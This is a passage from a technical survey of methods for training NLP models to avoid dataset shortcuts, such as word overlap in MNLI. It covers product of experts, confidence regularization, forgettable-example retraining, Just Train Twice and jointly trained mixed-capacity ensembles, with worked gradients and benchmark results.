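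If training works perfectly, the product equals the proportions in the data, and the main model's probabilities are therefore

m_k ∝ Pr(k | x) / p_k

Xiong and colleagues show that weighting by 1/p has the same ideal solution, though the two methods reach it differently. If p_k is Pr(k | b), that solution is the evidence without the shortcut. If the weak model has also learned some real inference, the division removes that as well. Clark and colleagues (2020) froze a weak model that had at most half the main model's parameters but did well on its own. The main model then always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, probably because it avoided valid ways of solving the task.

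The independence assumption often fails too. It fails in MNLI if something in the premise shows that word overlap is misleading, and about half of the counterexamples to the overlap rule have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. Clark and colleagues had already imitated this situation in 2019 by putting a digit in front of each hypothesis and a marker at the end. In 80% of the examples, the digit matched the label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, the digit was random, and a different marker distinguished these examples from the rest. The weak model saw only the digit, while the main model saw everything.

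The main model could detect from the marker when the weak model was guessing, and it learned to counteract the guess by favoring the other labels. On examples with a random digit, it gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label the digit indicated, whereas an unbiased model would give that label 33.3%.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, learned-mixin, raises the weak model's probabilities to a power g(x), which the main model computes for each input. When g(x) is near 0, the weak model has almost no effect. This worked on the planted digits, where the average probability was 34.5%. However, the main model can set g(x) to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which they saw happen on some data. They added a penalty to discourage this, but its strength needs tuning, and they tuned it on the test set. Another approach trains both models together while enforcing independence.

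### Three cases for the gradient

The effect of product of experts on a single example is easiest to see in the gradient, which tells training how far to move each of the main model's raw scores. A negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it. In ordinary training, the gradient is m_y − 1 for the correct label and m_k for each of the others. With product of experts, the combined probability e takes the place of m:

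gradient on the correct label's score = e_y − 1

gradient on any other label's score = e_k

Suppose there are three labels and the main model, at the start of training, gives each a probability of 1/3. The product then equals the weak model's probabilities. The table shows the gradient on the correct label's score under each method.

| Weak model's probabilities, correct label first | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Weight 1 − p | Weight 1/p |
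|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.44 | −2.00 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | −0.67 | −0.95 | −0.63 | −13.33 |

The main model learns little from an example when the weak model is confident and right. The gradient is −0.10, about a seventh of its size in ordinary training, and it shrinks quickly as the main model improves. Once the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the product gives it 0.99 and the gradient is −0.01, compared with −0.20 in ordinary training. If p reaches 1, the gradient is zero and the example has no effect.

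When the weak model gives every label the same probability, multiplying the main model's probabilities by the weak model's has no effect, so the example counts exactly as it would in ordinary training.

When the weak model is confident and wrong, the gradient is −0.95. This is about 1.4 times the ordinary gradient at the start of training, but it stays large for much longer. When the main model gives the correct label 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the product still gives the correct label only 0.30, so the gradient is −0.70, against −0.20 in ordinary training. The main model has to make the correct label 18 times as likely as the shortcut's label for the product to give the two equal probability. Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI has many examples of all three kinds. The weak model's confident mistakes matter most, because they teach the main model not to follow the shortcut.

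Product of experts also pushes in a different direction from reweighting. In the last row of the table, it lowers the score of the label that the weak model favoured with a gradient of 0.90 and that of the remaining label with only 0.05. The weight 1 − p lowers both with 0.32, because it changes how much an example counts but not what the example teaches. Writing the loss out shows where this comes from:

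−log e_y = −log m_y + log Σ_k p_k · m_k − log p

The last term doesn't depend on the main model, and −log m_y is the ordinary loss. He et al. treat the middle term as a regularizer, an added penalty that is large when the two models put their probability on the same labels. This discourages the main model from agreeing with the weak one. On an example that the weak model solves perfectly, the penalty's gradient exactly cancels the gradient of the ordinary loss.

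### Confidence regularization

Confidence regularization keeps the shortcut-solvable examples and trains the main model to be less sure about them. Utama and colleagues introduced it in *Mind the Trade-off*, with hand-built weak models, and reused it a few months later with the 2,000-example model. It needs a third network, the teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model and trains on the full data with the ordinary loss. Let t_k be the teacher's probability for label k. The main model trains on softened targets in place of the labels:

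s_k = t_k^(1 − p) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − p)

loss = −Σ_k s_k · log m_k

If p is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay as they are. If p is 1, every exponent is 0 and the target is 1/3 for each of three labels. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct label and 0.01 to each of the others. With p = 0.9, the target for the correct label falls to 0.44, and each of the others rises to 0.28. With p = 0.05, the target for the correct label falls only to 0.97.

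With confidence regularization, the first example's gradient on the correct label's score is 0.33 − 0.44 = −0.11 at the start of training, almost the same as with product of experts. Once the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, product of experts still pushes that probability up a little, while confidence regularization pushes it back down towards 0.44. But 0.44 is still the highest of the three targets, so the main model keeps learning which label is correct and should lose little or no in-distribution accuracy.

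The softened targets account for only part of the gain. Self-distillation, which trains a second network to copy a teacher's unscaled predictions, can improve a model without any debiasing. In *Mind the Trade-off*, self-distillation alone raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, and the full method reached 69.1%, so about two fifths of the improvement did not depend on the weak model.

The teacher requires an extra full training run, and *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out that it's hard to train everything together because the teacher must be trained first. The teacher has also learned the shortcut. If it gets a counterexample wrong, p is low and the formula passes the mistake on almost unchanged. The damage may be small, since a teacher that fits its training data closely will get most counterexamples right, but the correct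 label enters the loss only through p and the teacher.

The method also needs enough examples that the shortcut doesn't solve, and QQP has too few. Most of its targets are close to uniform and teach the main model little. Utama and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy dropped on QQP, mainly on pairs labelled "duplicate".

### The lost training signal and two repairs

Example reweighting and product of experts lose much more of the training signal. Given its accuracy and confidence, the 2,000-example model must assign the correct label a probability above 0.9 on at least half of the training examples, and reweighting cuts the weight of these examples to less than a tenth of normal. Many of them also contain useful information. For example, the main model may still learn how passives work from a pair with high word overlap and the label entailment.

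Utama and colleagues found that when a main model trained by product of experts on MNLI lost in-distribution accuracy, the loss came largely from examples that the weak model solves. Adding the weak model back at test time restored the accuracy to that of ordinary BERT, but also brought back the poor performance on HANS. So the main model had learned the task except for what the weak model had learned, as the method intends, and the missing part helps accuracy on ordinary data.

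Small gradients also slow training. He et al. trained BERT for 8 epochs with product of experts, compared with 4 with the ordinary loss. When they deleted the examples that the weak model got right, in-distribution accuracy fell much further.

Some loss would remain even with unlimited data, because dividing by p_k can make the main model favour the less probable label. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for two equally common labels, this happens exactly when the weak model overestimates the probability of the more probable label.

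**Annealing.** Utama and colleagues weaken the weak model's influence step by step during training. At step t out of T, they raise its probabilities to a power α_t and rescale them:

p_k becomes p_k^α_t / Σ_j p_j^α_t, with α_t = 1 − t · (1 − a) / T

The exponent starts at 1 and falls linearly to a minimum a, which is 0.8 in their main experiments. At 0.8, the example's weak-model probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.919, 0.091 and 0.091. Dividing by their sum, 1.101, gives the correct label a probability of 0.83. The table shows the same example at other exponents, along with the product-of-experts gradient when the main model's predictions are still uniform.

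| Exponent | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's probability for the correct label | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gradient on the correct label's score | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −0.53 | −0.67 |

At an exponent of 0, the weak model's probabilities are uniform and training is ordinary. An exponent of 0.8 moves training only slightly toward this, and only at the very end. The effect is even smaller when the weak model is more confident, since a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.97. With product of experts, annealing still raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9%, but it lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7 points.

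Utama and colleagues then tested how far the exponent can fall. They trained on QQP with example reweighting, set the exponent's minimum to 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, and tested on PAWS. PAWS scores worsened as they lowered the minimum. The trade-off with in-distribution performance was still reasonable down to 0.6, but at 0 the model was back at the baseline. They recommend 0.6 or 0.8. The model with a minimum of 0 apparently learned the shortcut once the shortcut-solvable examples regained weight, even though those examples had reduced weight for most of its training.

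Do and colleagues anneal in the opposite direction. They start with equal weights for all examples, so that the main model learns from everything, and gradually move to the debiasing weights. If the end of training matters as much as the PAWS result suggests, this order should be safer, though their evidence comes only from images.

**The mixed loss.** Sanh and colleagues keep the weak model's influence constant and add some ordinary training throughout:

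loss = −log e_y − 0.3 · log m_y

In the example, the gradient on the shortcut-solvable case becomes −0.10 − 0.3 · 0.67 = −0.30, three times as large as before. The counterexample's gradient grows from −0.95 to −1.15. At the start of training, the counterexample's gradient is therefore about 4 times as large as the shortcut-solvable example's, compared with 9.5 times with product of experts alone. Unlike annealing at 0.8, the mixed loss also restores some gradient where the weak model is almost certain, because the ordinary term doesn't depend on p.

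The ordinary term also rewards the shortcut, so adding it to product of experts weakens the debiasing. The mixed loss raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered it from 56.4% to 41.4% on the half of HANS where the overlap rule fails. Ordinary BERT gets 26.7% on that half. Sanh and colleagues also found that the main model's losses correlated more closely with the weak model's under the mixed loss than under product of experts alone. As they increased the weight of the ordinary term, in-distribution accuracy rose and accuracy on HANS fell.

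The trade-off was milder on SQuAD, a question-answering data set in which the model marks the answer in a passage. Its challenge set adds distracting sentences to the passages. The mixed loss raised the score from 83.1 to 86.5 on ordinary questions and from 54.9 to 56.8 on the challenge set. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the weak model had learned more useful things on SQuAD, so that removing all of them did harm.

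## Using a model's own training errors

The losses described so far need a probability for every label from the weak model. A cruder approach records only which training examples a model gets wrong, then trains more on those examples with the ordinary loss. Researchers have tested two main versions on text. One lists the examples that a small model forgets during training. The other, called Just Train Twice, lists the mistakes that a full-size model makes after a short training run.

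### Forgettable examples

A model sees each training example once per epoch, so we can record each time whether it gets the example right. A forgetting event occurs when the model gets an example wrong after getting it right the previous time. This happens because each training step adjusts the model to a few examples and can undo what it learned from others. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) counts an example as forgettable if it has at least one forgetting event or if the model never gets it right.

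Suppose a bag-of-words model trains on the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". In the first epoch, the model learns the overlap rule and wrongly answers "entailment". By the second, it has fitted this pair and answers correctly. In the third, it trains on thousands more entailed pairs with high overlap and goes back to answering "entailment", which is a forgetting event. The model gets the pair right again in epochs 4 and 5, but the pair still counts as forgettable. The table shows this record beside three others.

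| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Forgetting events | Forgettable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and actor | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | 1 | yes |
| Never learned | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 | yes |
| Learned late | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 0 | no |
| Learned at once | right | right | right | right | right | 0 | no |

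The definition misses the case in the third row. A counterexample that the model memorises in epoch 4 and does not forget never gets on the list.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model with 560,000 parameters on MNLI for five epochs. Of the 392,703 training examples, 63,390 (16%) were forgettable, meaning that the model forgot them or never learned them. The number was 46,740 for a BiLSTM, a small network that reads the words in order, and 17,748 for BERT-base. The bag-of-words model had 64% accuracy on the development set, but it must have finished with at least 84% of the training examples right, because any example it got wrong in the last epoch counts as forgettable. It had memorised many training examples, presumably including some counterexamples.

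Even so, the forgettable examples look quite different from the rest of the data. The table gives word overlap and negation for MNLI. Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Negation is the percentage of hypotheses that contain "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" or "any".

| | All of MNLI | Bag-of-words forgettables | BERT forgettables |
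|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, entailment | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Word overlap, other labels | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Negation, contradiction | 31.5% | 9.9% | 14.2% |
| Negation, other labels | 10.4% | 11.5% | 12.3% |

In the bag-of-words list, the links between overlap and entailment and between negation and contradiction reverse slightly. For negation, this is mostly because the model learns the contradictions that contain a negation and doesn't forget them, so they drop out of the list. Negations are hardly more common among the list's other labels than in the full data. BERT's list is less useful for countering the shortcut. On FEVER, negations are still more common in it among refuted claims (6.3%) than among the others (2.5%), while in the bag-of-words list the order is reversed (1.6% and 3.1%).

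### A second round of fine-tuning

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tune BERT-base on all the MNLI training data for 3 epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, then on only the forgettable examples for 3 more epochs with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. They also vary the set used in the second round to find out where any gain comes from.

| Set used in the second round | Examples | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
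| No second round | – | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Random examples | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| BERT's own forgettables | 17,748 | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| BiLSTM forgettables | 46,740 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Bag-of-words forgettables | 63,390 | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Forgettables of a hand-built overlap classifier | about 200,000 | 83.9 | 69.5 |

The random set shows that extra training alone has almost no effect. Extra training on the bag-of-words list also worked as well on HANS as training on the list from a classifier built to detect word overlap.

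The bag-of-words model's list of training errors works better than BERT's own, and not only because it is longer. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut it at random to 17,748 examples, it still did significantly better. They suggest that small models memorise less, but the bag-of-words model's accuracy drops by at least 20 points from training to development data, and BERT's by at most 16. A more likely reason is that the two models fail on different kinds of examples. Word overlap often misleads the bag-of-words model, whereas many of the examples BERT gets wrong are probably hard or mislabelled.

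In these text experiments, the main model has to learn the task from all the examples first and correct itself afterwards, the order Do and colleagues also chose when they annealed their weights. BERT reached only 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS when it trained on its own forgettable examples from the start, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% when it trained on a random set of the same size. When it trained only on the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, it reached 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% for a random set of that size, though it did slightly better than the random set on HANS (55.4% against 51.8%). These results differ from image classification, where Toneva and colleagues, who introduced forgetting events, had found that a model can learn most of a task from the forgettable examples.

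Part of the gain on HANS comes from the model answering "entailment" less readily. Before the second round, BERT already gave entailed HANS pairs higher entailment probabilities than non-entailed pairs, but only a very high threshold separated the two groups. After the second round, the best threshold was 0.5. The accuracies on the MNLI development set fit this account. Accuracy on entailed pairs with high overlap fell from 89.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap rose only from 85.5% to 86.9%. The main model became less likely to predict entailment for high-overlap pairs in general, which helps on HANS, where half of them are not entailed.

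Results on the other data sets vary. On FEVER, the bag-of-words list raised accuracy both on the first release of FEVER-Symmetric, from 57.7% to 61.0%, and on ordinary data, from 86.1% to 87.1%. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs, but always answering "non-duplicate" would still score higher. XLNet-large, a larger pretrained language model, also improved on HANS, from 76.1% to 83.1%.

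The same list did not improve accuracy on the hard part of MNLI, where the shortcuts are in the hypothesis. To raise accuracy there from 76.5% to 78.0%, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had to train a BiLSTM on the hypotheses alone and use its forgettable examples, which amounts to specifying the shortcut in advance. A small model's mistakes seem to reflect its strongest shortcut, which in MNLI is apparently word overlap.

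### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do without a small model. They use the same architecture for both training runs, BERT in the case of text, and weaken the first model only by stopping it early:

1. Train a model on all the data with the ordinary loss for T epochs.
2. Run it on the training data and collect every example it gets wrong. This is the error set.
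3. Make a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set with the ordinary loss, and use it alone at test time.

If E is the error set and ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example, the second model minimises

λ · Σ_{in E} ℓ + Σ_{not in E} ℓ

The stopping time T determines which examples are in the error set. A model that trains for long enough fits nearly all its training data, including the counterexamples, so the error set is almost empty. A model that has hardly trained makes mistakes on all kinds of examples. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the method worked well when T was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse at 20 or 100. For MNLI and CivilComments, Liu and colleagues tried only 1 and 2 epochs and chose 2. They also trained the first model with plain stochastic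 gradient descent and the second with AdamW, the usual optimizer for BERT, because this combination gave the best results.

The factor λ determines how much the list affects training, and λ = 1 gives ordinary training. For both text data sets, Liu and colleagues chose 6, the largest of the three values they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. For Waterbirds they used 100. Choosing T and λ requires validation data with group labels, so someone has to know the shortcut at that stage.

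They judge the method by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut feature (for example, neutral pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word) and report accuracy on the lowest-scoring group. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% with ordinary training to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%, and average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.1%.

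*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) describes a method intended to avoid the need to choose a stopping time. It trains the model to the end, perturbs the inputs and lists the examples whose predictions flip. The idea is that a small perturbation is less likely to change a prediction based on a shared rule than a memorised one. Rebalancing the training data with this list raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds image dataset from 57.3% to 80.8%. It is unclear whether the method would work on text, since changing a word can change the correct label.

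### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the training data's group labels only to inspect the error set. On MNLI, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. The error set contained 67.1% of these pairs, which made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set. Together, these figures imply that the error set held about 30% of all training examples. The table gives each group's concentration in the error set, meaning its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. The third column is calculated from that.

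| Group in MNLI | Concentration in the error set | Share of the group on the list | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 2.2 | 67% | 67.9% |
| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 41% | 77.0% |
| Entailment, negation | 1.14 | 35% | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 33% | 81.8% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 22% | 86.1% |
| Contradiction, negation | 0.19 | 6% | 94.5% |

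As intended, the lower a group's accuracy after ordinary training, the larger the share of its examples on the list. Contradictions with a negation, which the shortcut classifies correctly, are almost absent. With λ = 6, the average neutral pair with a negation counts 3.4 times as much as the average contradiction with one, so training pushes the second model less toward linking negation to contradiction. But the list misses nearly two thirds of the entailed pairs with a negation, which are also counterexamples to the shortcut.

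On CivilComments, the error set contained 96.9% of the worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians, and that group was 8.6 times as common in the error set as in the data. But toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set whichever identity they mentioned, so this result is less of an improvement over MNLI than it appears. The counterexamples to the identity shortcut are non-toxic comments that mention an identity, and these were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the data.

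On CivilComments, the first model apparently labeled nearly every comment non-toxic, so its errors are almost exactly the toxic comments. These make up about 11% of the data, and including six copies of each raises their share to about 43%. Just Train Twice therefore mostly balances the two labels on this dataset. Liu and colleagues themselves note that label balancing does about as well there as a method that uses group labels in training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most of the imbalance between the CivilComments groups to the scarcity of toxic comments. The MNLI result is better evidence that the method weakens a shortcut, because MNLI's labels are already balanced, but the gain there is less than half as large.

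The image experiments also suggest that the make-up of the error set matters more than the individual examples in it. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. When they instead removed the waterbirds on water, which have the rarer label but can be classified correctly using the shortcut, it fell to 80.7%. Updating the set every 10 or 20 epochs from the second model's mistakes reduced accuracy to between 72% and 77%, presumably because those mistakes have less to do with the shortcut as the model improves.

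### A list or a weight for every example

A list of the first model's errors doesn't include how confident the model was. The table compares Just Train Twice with the weight 1 − p for four examples, where p is the probability the first model assigns to the correct label. The weights are relative to the first example.

| | p = 0.95, right | p = 0.40, right | p = 0.30, wrong | p = 0.05, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
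| Weight 1 − p | 1 | 12 | 14 | 19 |
| Just Train Twice, λ = 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The first model's predictions for the two middle examples are almost equally uncertain, but only one of the examples gets on the list. A confident mistake, the clearest sign of a shortcut, counts no more than a near miss. The list also doesn't record which wrong label the first model predicted, whereas product of experts uses that information to push the main model away from the shortcut's answer.

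A list of training errors needs no calibration, and no example's weight is more than λ times another's. Even so, the 30% of MNLI examples on the list receive about 72% of the total weight, which probably explains why average accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

The closest soft counterpart is AFR, which trains an ordinary model and then retrains only its last layer, giving more weight to examples the model did poorly on. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that AFR gets a worst-group accuracy of 73.4% and an average accuracy of 81.4% on MNLI, against 72.6% and 78.6% for Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, AFR is slightly behind on both, with 68.7% and 89.8% against 69.3% and 91.1%. The Just Train Twice figures are the ones Liu and colleagues published, so the comparison isn't like-for-like. Soft weights seem to preserve some average accuracy on MNLI but make little difference to the worst group.

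A list of a model's training mistakes includes mislabelled examples, as do a weak model's most confident errors. Suppose 5% of MNLI is mislabelled. A good first model would put nearly all of that 5% on the list, along with neutral pairs containing a negation, which make up 0.7% of the data. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) rejects making the first model robust to label noise, since a robust model still lists the mislabelled examples. Selecting examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its mistakes helps with noisy labels but gives worse results on clean data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) upweights only groups that a simple function can pick out, on the grounds that randomly mislabelled examples have no simple feature in common.

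For text, the most direct evidence comes from Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*. They ran Just Train Twice on FEVER and MNLI, but removed outliers from the error set before the second training run. An outlier is an example whose internal representation in the first model lies unusually far from the average for its label. They checked 100 random outliers and 100 other examples from each data set by hand. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers and 1 of the others were mislabelled; in MNLI, 10 and 4 were. In one mislabelled FEVER example, the claim gave 1968 as the release year of the song "Nice & Slow", but the annotator had marked it as supported by evidence that gave 1998.

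Removing about 1,800 outliers from the MNLI error set raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 77.3% and left average accuracy at 83.0%. On FEVER, removing about 2,100 raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4% but didn't help the worst group, supported claims that contain a negation. Just Train Twice had hardly helped that group before the removal, scoring 50.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, against 48.6% for ordinary training. The training data contain only 1,267 claims of this kind, 0.7% of the total.

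Soft weights don't solve the problem either. In the table above, a confidently wrong prediction on a mislabelled example gets a weight of 19, compared with 6 from the list. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 66.2% to 63.3% on CivilComments. They attribute the smaller drop to the tuning, which had chosen almost equal weights for all examples, so that AFR was little more than ordinary training with balanced labels.

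Just Train Twice needs much more computation than using a small weak model. On MNLI, the copies make each epoch of the second run about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one. If the second run uses all five epochs that Liu and colleagues allow, the total equals about 15 ordinary epochs, compared with 5 for training once. Each new value of λ or T also requires another full run of the second model.

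The forgettable-example method takes less time to train. On the four-GPU machine that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used, BERT-base takes about 90 minutes for its 3 epochs on MNLI. Training the bag-of-words model adds 20 to 30 minutes, and the second round of training, on 16% of the data, should add about 15.

Several later methods reduce computation by leaving most of the network unchanged. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, retrain only the last layer, on data that the rest of the network was not trained on. They use a small amount of group-labelled data because they consider inferring groups from mistakes too sensitive to overfitting. LEIA, a 2026 method in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, still uses mistakes. It finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which errors concentrate,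 and adjusts the classifier's scores only along those directions. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 72.9%, compared with 69.3% for Just Train Twice, and is the highest in that comparison among methods without group labels for the training data.

Jo and colleagues' own method trains the model only once, weighting each example by how closely its features in a pretrained model match those of a small reference set. It reaches 71.0% on CivilComments, but the reference set consists of non-toxic comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't, so building it requires knowing the shortcut.

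## Training the weak and the main model together

In the methods so far, researchers train the weak model, freeze it, and then train the main model. This is still common. Jeon and colleagues did it in 2023, and the standard baselines in *DBR* (2025) do it too. If the frozen weak model has learned some real inference, later training can't correct this, which is why both Sanh and colleagues and Utama and colleagues keep their weak models poor.

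In 2020, Clark and colleagues wanted stronger weak models that would pick up many kinds of shortcut. On questions about images, their weak model got 67% right when trained alone, compared with 73% for the main model. Freezing weak models this strong had left the main model close to chance in some cases, so they trained the two models together.

Joint training already existed for known shortcuts. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* trained a hand-built model together with the main model and reports results similar to those of the two-step method that Clark and colleagues published the same year. It describes the single step mainly as more convenient. That makes sense, because a hand-built model can learn only from the features it receives, no matter when it trains. A weak model that reads the whole input can learn much more, so what the main model is doing during joint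 training matters more.

### Mixed capacity ensembles

Clark and colleagues call their method mixed capacity ensembling. For MNLI, the main model is BERT-base. The weak model is a small network without pretraining that matches the words of the two sentences against each other and mostly ignores their order. Both train on one loss:

loss = −log e_y − 0.2 · log p_y

Here e_y is the probability that the product of the two models' predictions assigns to the correct label, and p_y is the probability that the weak model assigns to it. The extra loss term applies only to the weak model, whereas in the mixed loss of Sanh and colleagues it applies to the main model.

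Both models can learn that "not" suggests contradiction. If the weak model learns it, both terms of the loss fall, but if the main model learns it, only the first term falls. Training therefore tends to put simple patterns into the weak model. Only the main model can learn patterns that are too complex for the weak model.

Because the extra term is small, the two models can still share a shortcut. Suppose the three labels are equally common overall, but 90% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions and the other two labels make up 5% each. If the weak model predicts exactly these proportions, the main model can ignore the negation. But if both models give contradiction 0.68 and the other labels 0.16 each, their normalized product is also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The main model has then learned half of the shortcut, and the extra term raises the loss by only about 0.03 per example compared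 with the first solution.

To prevent this, Clark and colleagues force the two models to be independent given the label, which is the assumption behind product of experts. For each batch of training examples, they do the following:

1. Draw at least 256 examples, with every label well represented. Each network produces one score per label for each example.
2. For each network separately, fit a small linear classifier that predicts the labels of this batch as well as it can from that network's scores. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution from jumping when the scores change slightly.
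3. Multiply the two classifiers' predictions, taking account of how common each label is, and compute the loss.
4. Update both networks. The gradient passes through step 2, so it includes the effect that a change in the scores would have on the fitted classifier.

In the example, step 2 would raise each model's 0.68 to 0.90, the best prediction from the negation alone. The product would then give contradiction a probability of 0.994, which is too confident, and the average loss on these pairs would rise from 0.39 to 0.58. Training can lower the loss again by making one of the two models stop using the negation, and the extra term favors making the main model stop.

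Step 2 needs the labels, which are not available at test time. Clark and colleagues therefore fit the classifier once on a large sample of the training data and use that version with the main model.

Simple patterns are sometimes legitimate. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, a question that starts with "How many" needs a number as its answer, whatever the image shows. The method may put this knowledge into the weak model, leaving the main model without it. For such tasks, Clark and colleagues keep the weak model at test time, but only to rule out answers. They delete every answer to which the weak model gives a probability below a threshold, and the main model chooses among the rest. They set the threshold so low that it removes the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on ordinary data.

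### What the independence constraint adds

Clark and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. They also tried an adversarial alternative to step 2. The alternative trains extra classifiers to predict one model's output from the other's output and the correct label, while the two models train to make those classifiers fail. The table gives averages over ten runs. VQA-CP is a visual question-answering data set in which the most common answer to a type of question differs between training and test data. For example, the most common answer to "What color is..." is "white" in the training data and "black" in the test data.

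| | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 84.3 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 57.7 |
| Full method | 83.3 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| No independence constraint | 83.4 | 77.2 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Refit, but no gradient through it | 83.9 | 76.4 | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial alternative | 83.4 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 66.1 |

On text, the constraint adds almost nothing. The joint loss alone scores within 0.4 points of the full method on both challenge sets, and refitting the classifiers without passing the gradient through them is worse than not refitting. The overall gain on HANS is only about 3 points.

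The constraint looks much more useful on VQA-CP, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because Clark and colleagues weighted the extra term at 0.2 everywhere, which is the best value for the full method on VQA-CP. With a weight of 0.1, the version without the constraint reaches 65.4%, and the gap shrinks from about 9 points to 3. The gap is larger without the step that rules out answers. The full method then scores 66.1%, while the version without the constraint scores 37.3% at a weight of 0.2 and 55.8% at 0.1, both below a model with no debiasing.

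On images of animals with misleading backgrounds, the constraint lowered accuracy on the hardest images from 81.0% to 80.0%. Clark and colleagues think this is because the network gets nearly 100% of the training data right, so the refit has no sensible solution.

The weak model must have less capacity than the main model. When Clark and colleagues used the same network for both, results were consistently poor and often worse than with no debiasing. The weak model often did as well as the main model on ordinary data, or better, because an equally capable weak model can learn the whole task and the extra term rewards it for doing so. Using a lower layer of the main model as the weak model helped only in some cases. On the animal images, a branch after the first block worked best, one after the second gave a smaller gain, and one after the third gave none. On MNLI, they could not get a gain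 from layer 3 or layer 6 of BERT, and they suspect that even BERT's lower layers are too capable.

If the weak model is poor enough, it may not matter much whether it is frozen or trained alongside the main model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* compares several methods on MNLI, and the largest gains on the HANS counterexamples come from debiased focal loss with a tiny BERT as the weak model, trained either jointly or beforehand. In both cases, the main model stopped using the overlap shortcut in its predictions, but a separate classifier could extract the shortcut more easily from the main model's internal representation.

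### Learning from Failure

The weak and main models can be the same size if they train on different losses. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit relied on colour and got only 50% right when colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96% for a network trained without that correlation. A network trained on the correlated images to recognise the colour was unaffected by the digit. A correlation therefore does harm only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues also found that the loss on examples the shortcut solves falls quickly to almost zero, while the loss on counterexamples first rises and then falls.

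Their method amplifies this early behaviour in one network and trains a second network to compensate for it. The first network, which serves as the weak model, trains on the generalized cross-entropy loss, where p is its probability for the correct label:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

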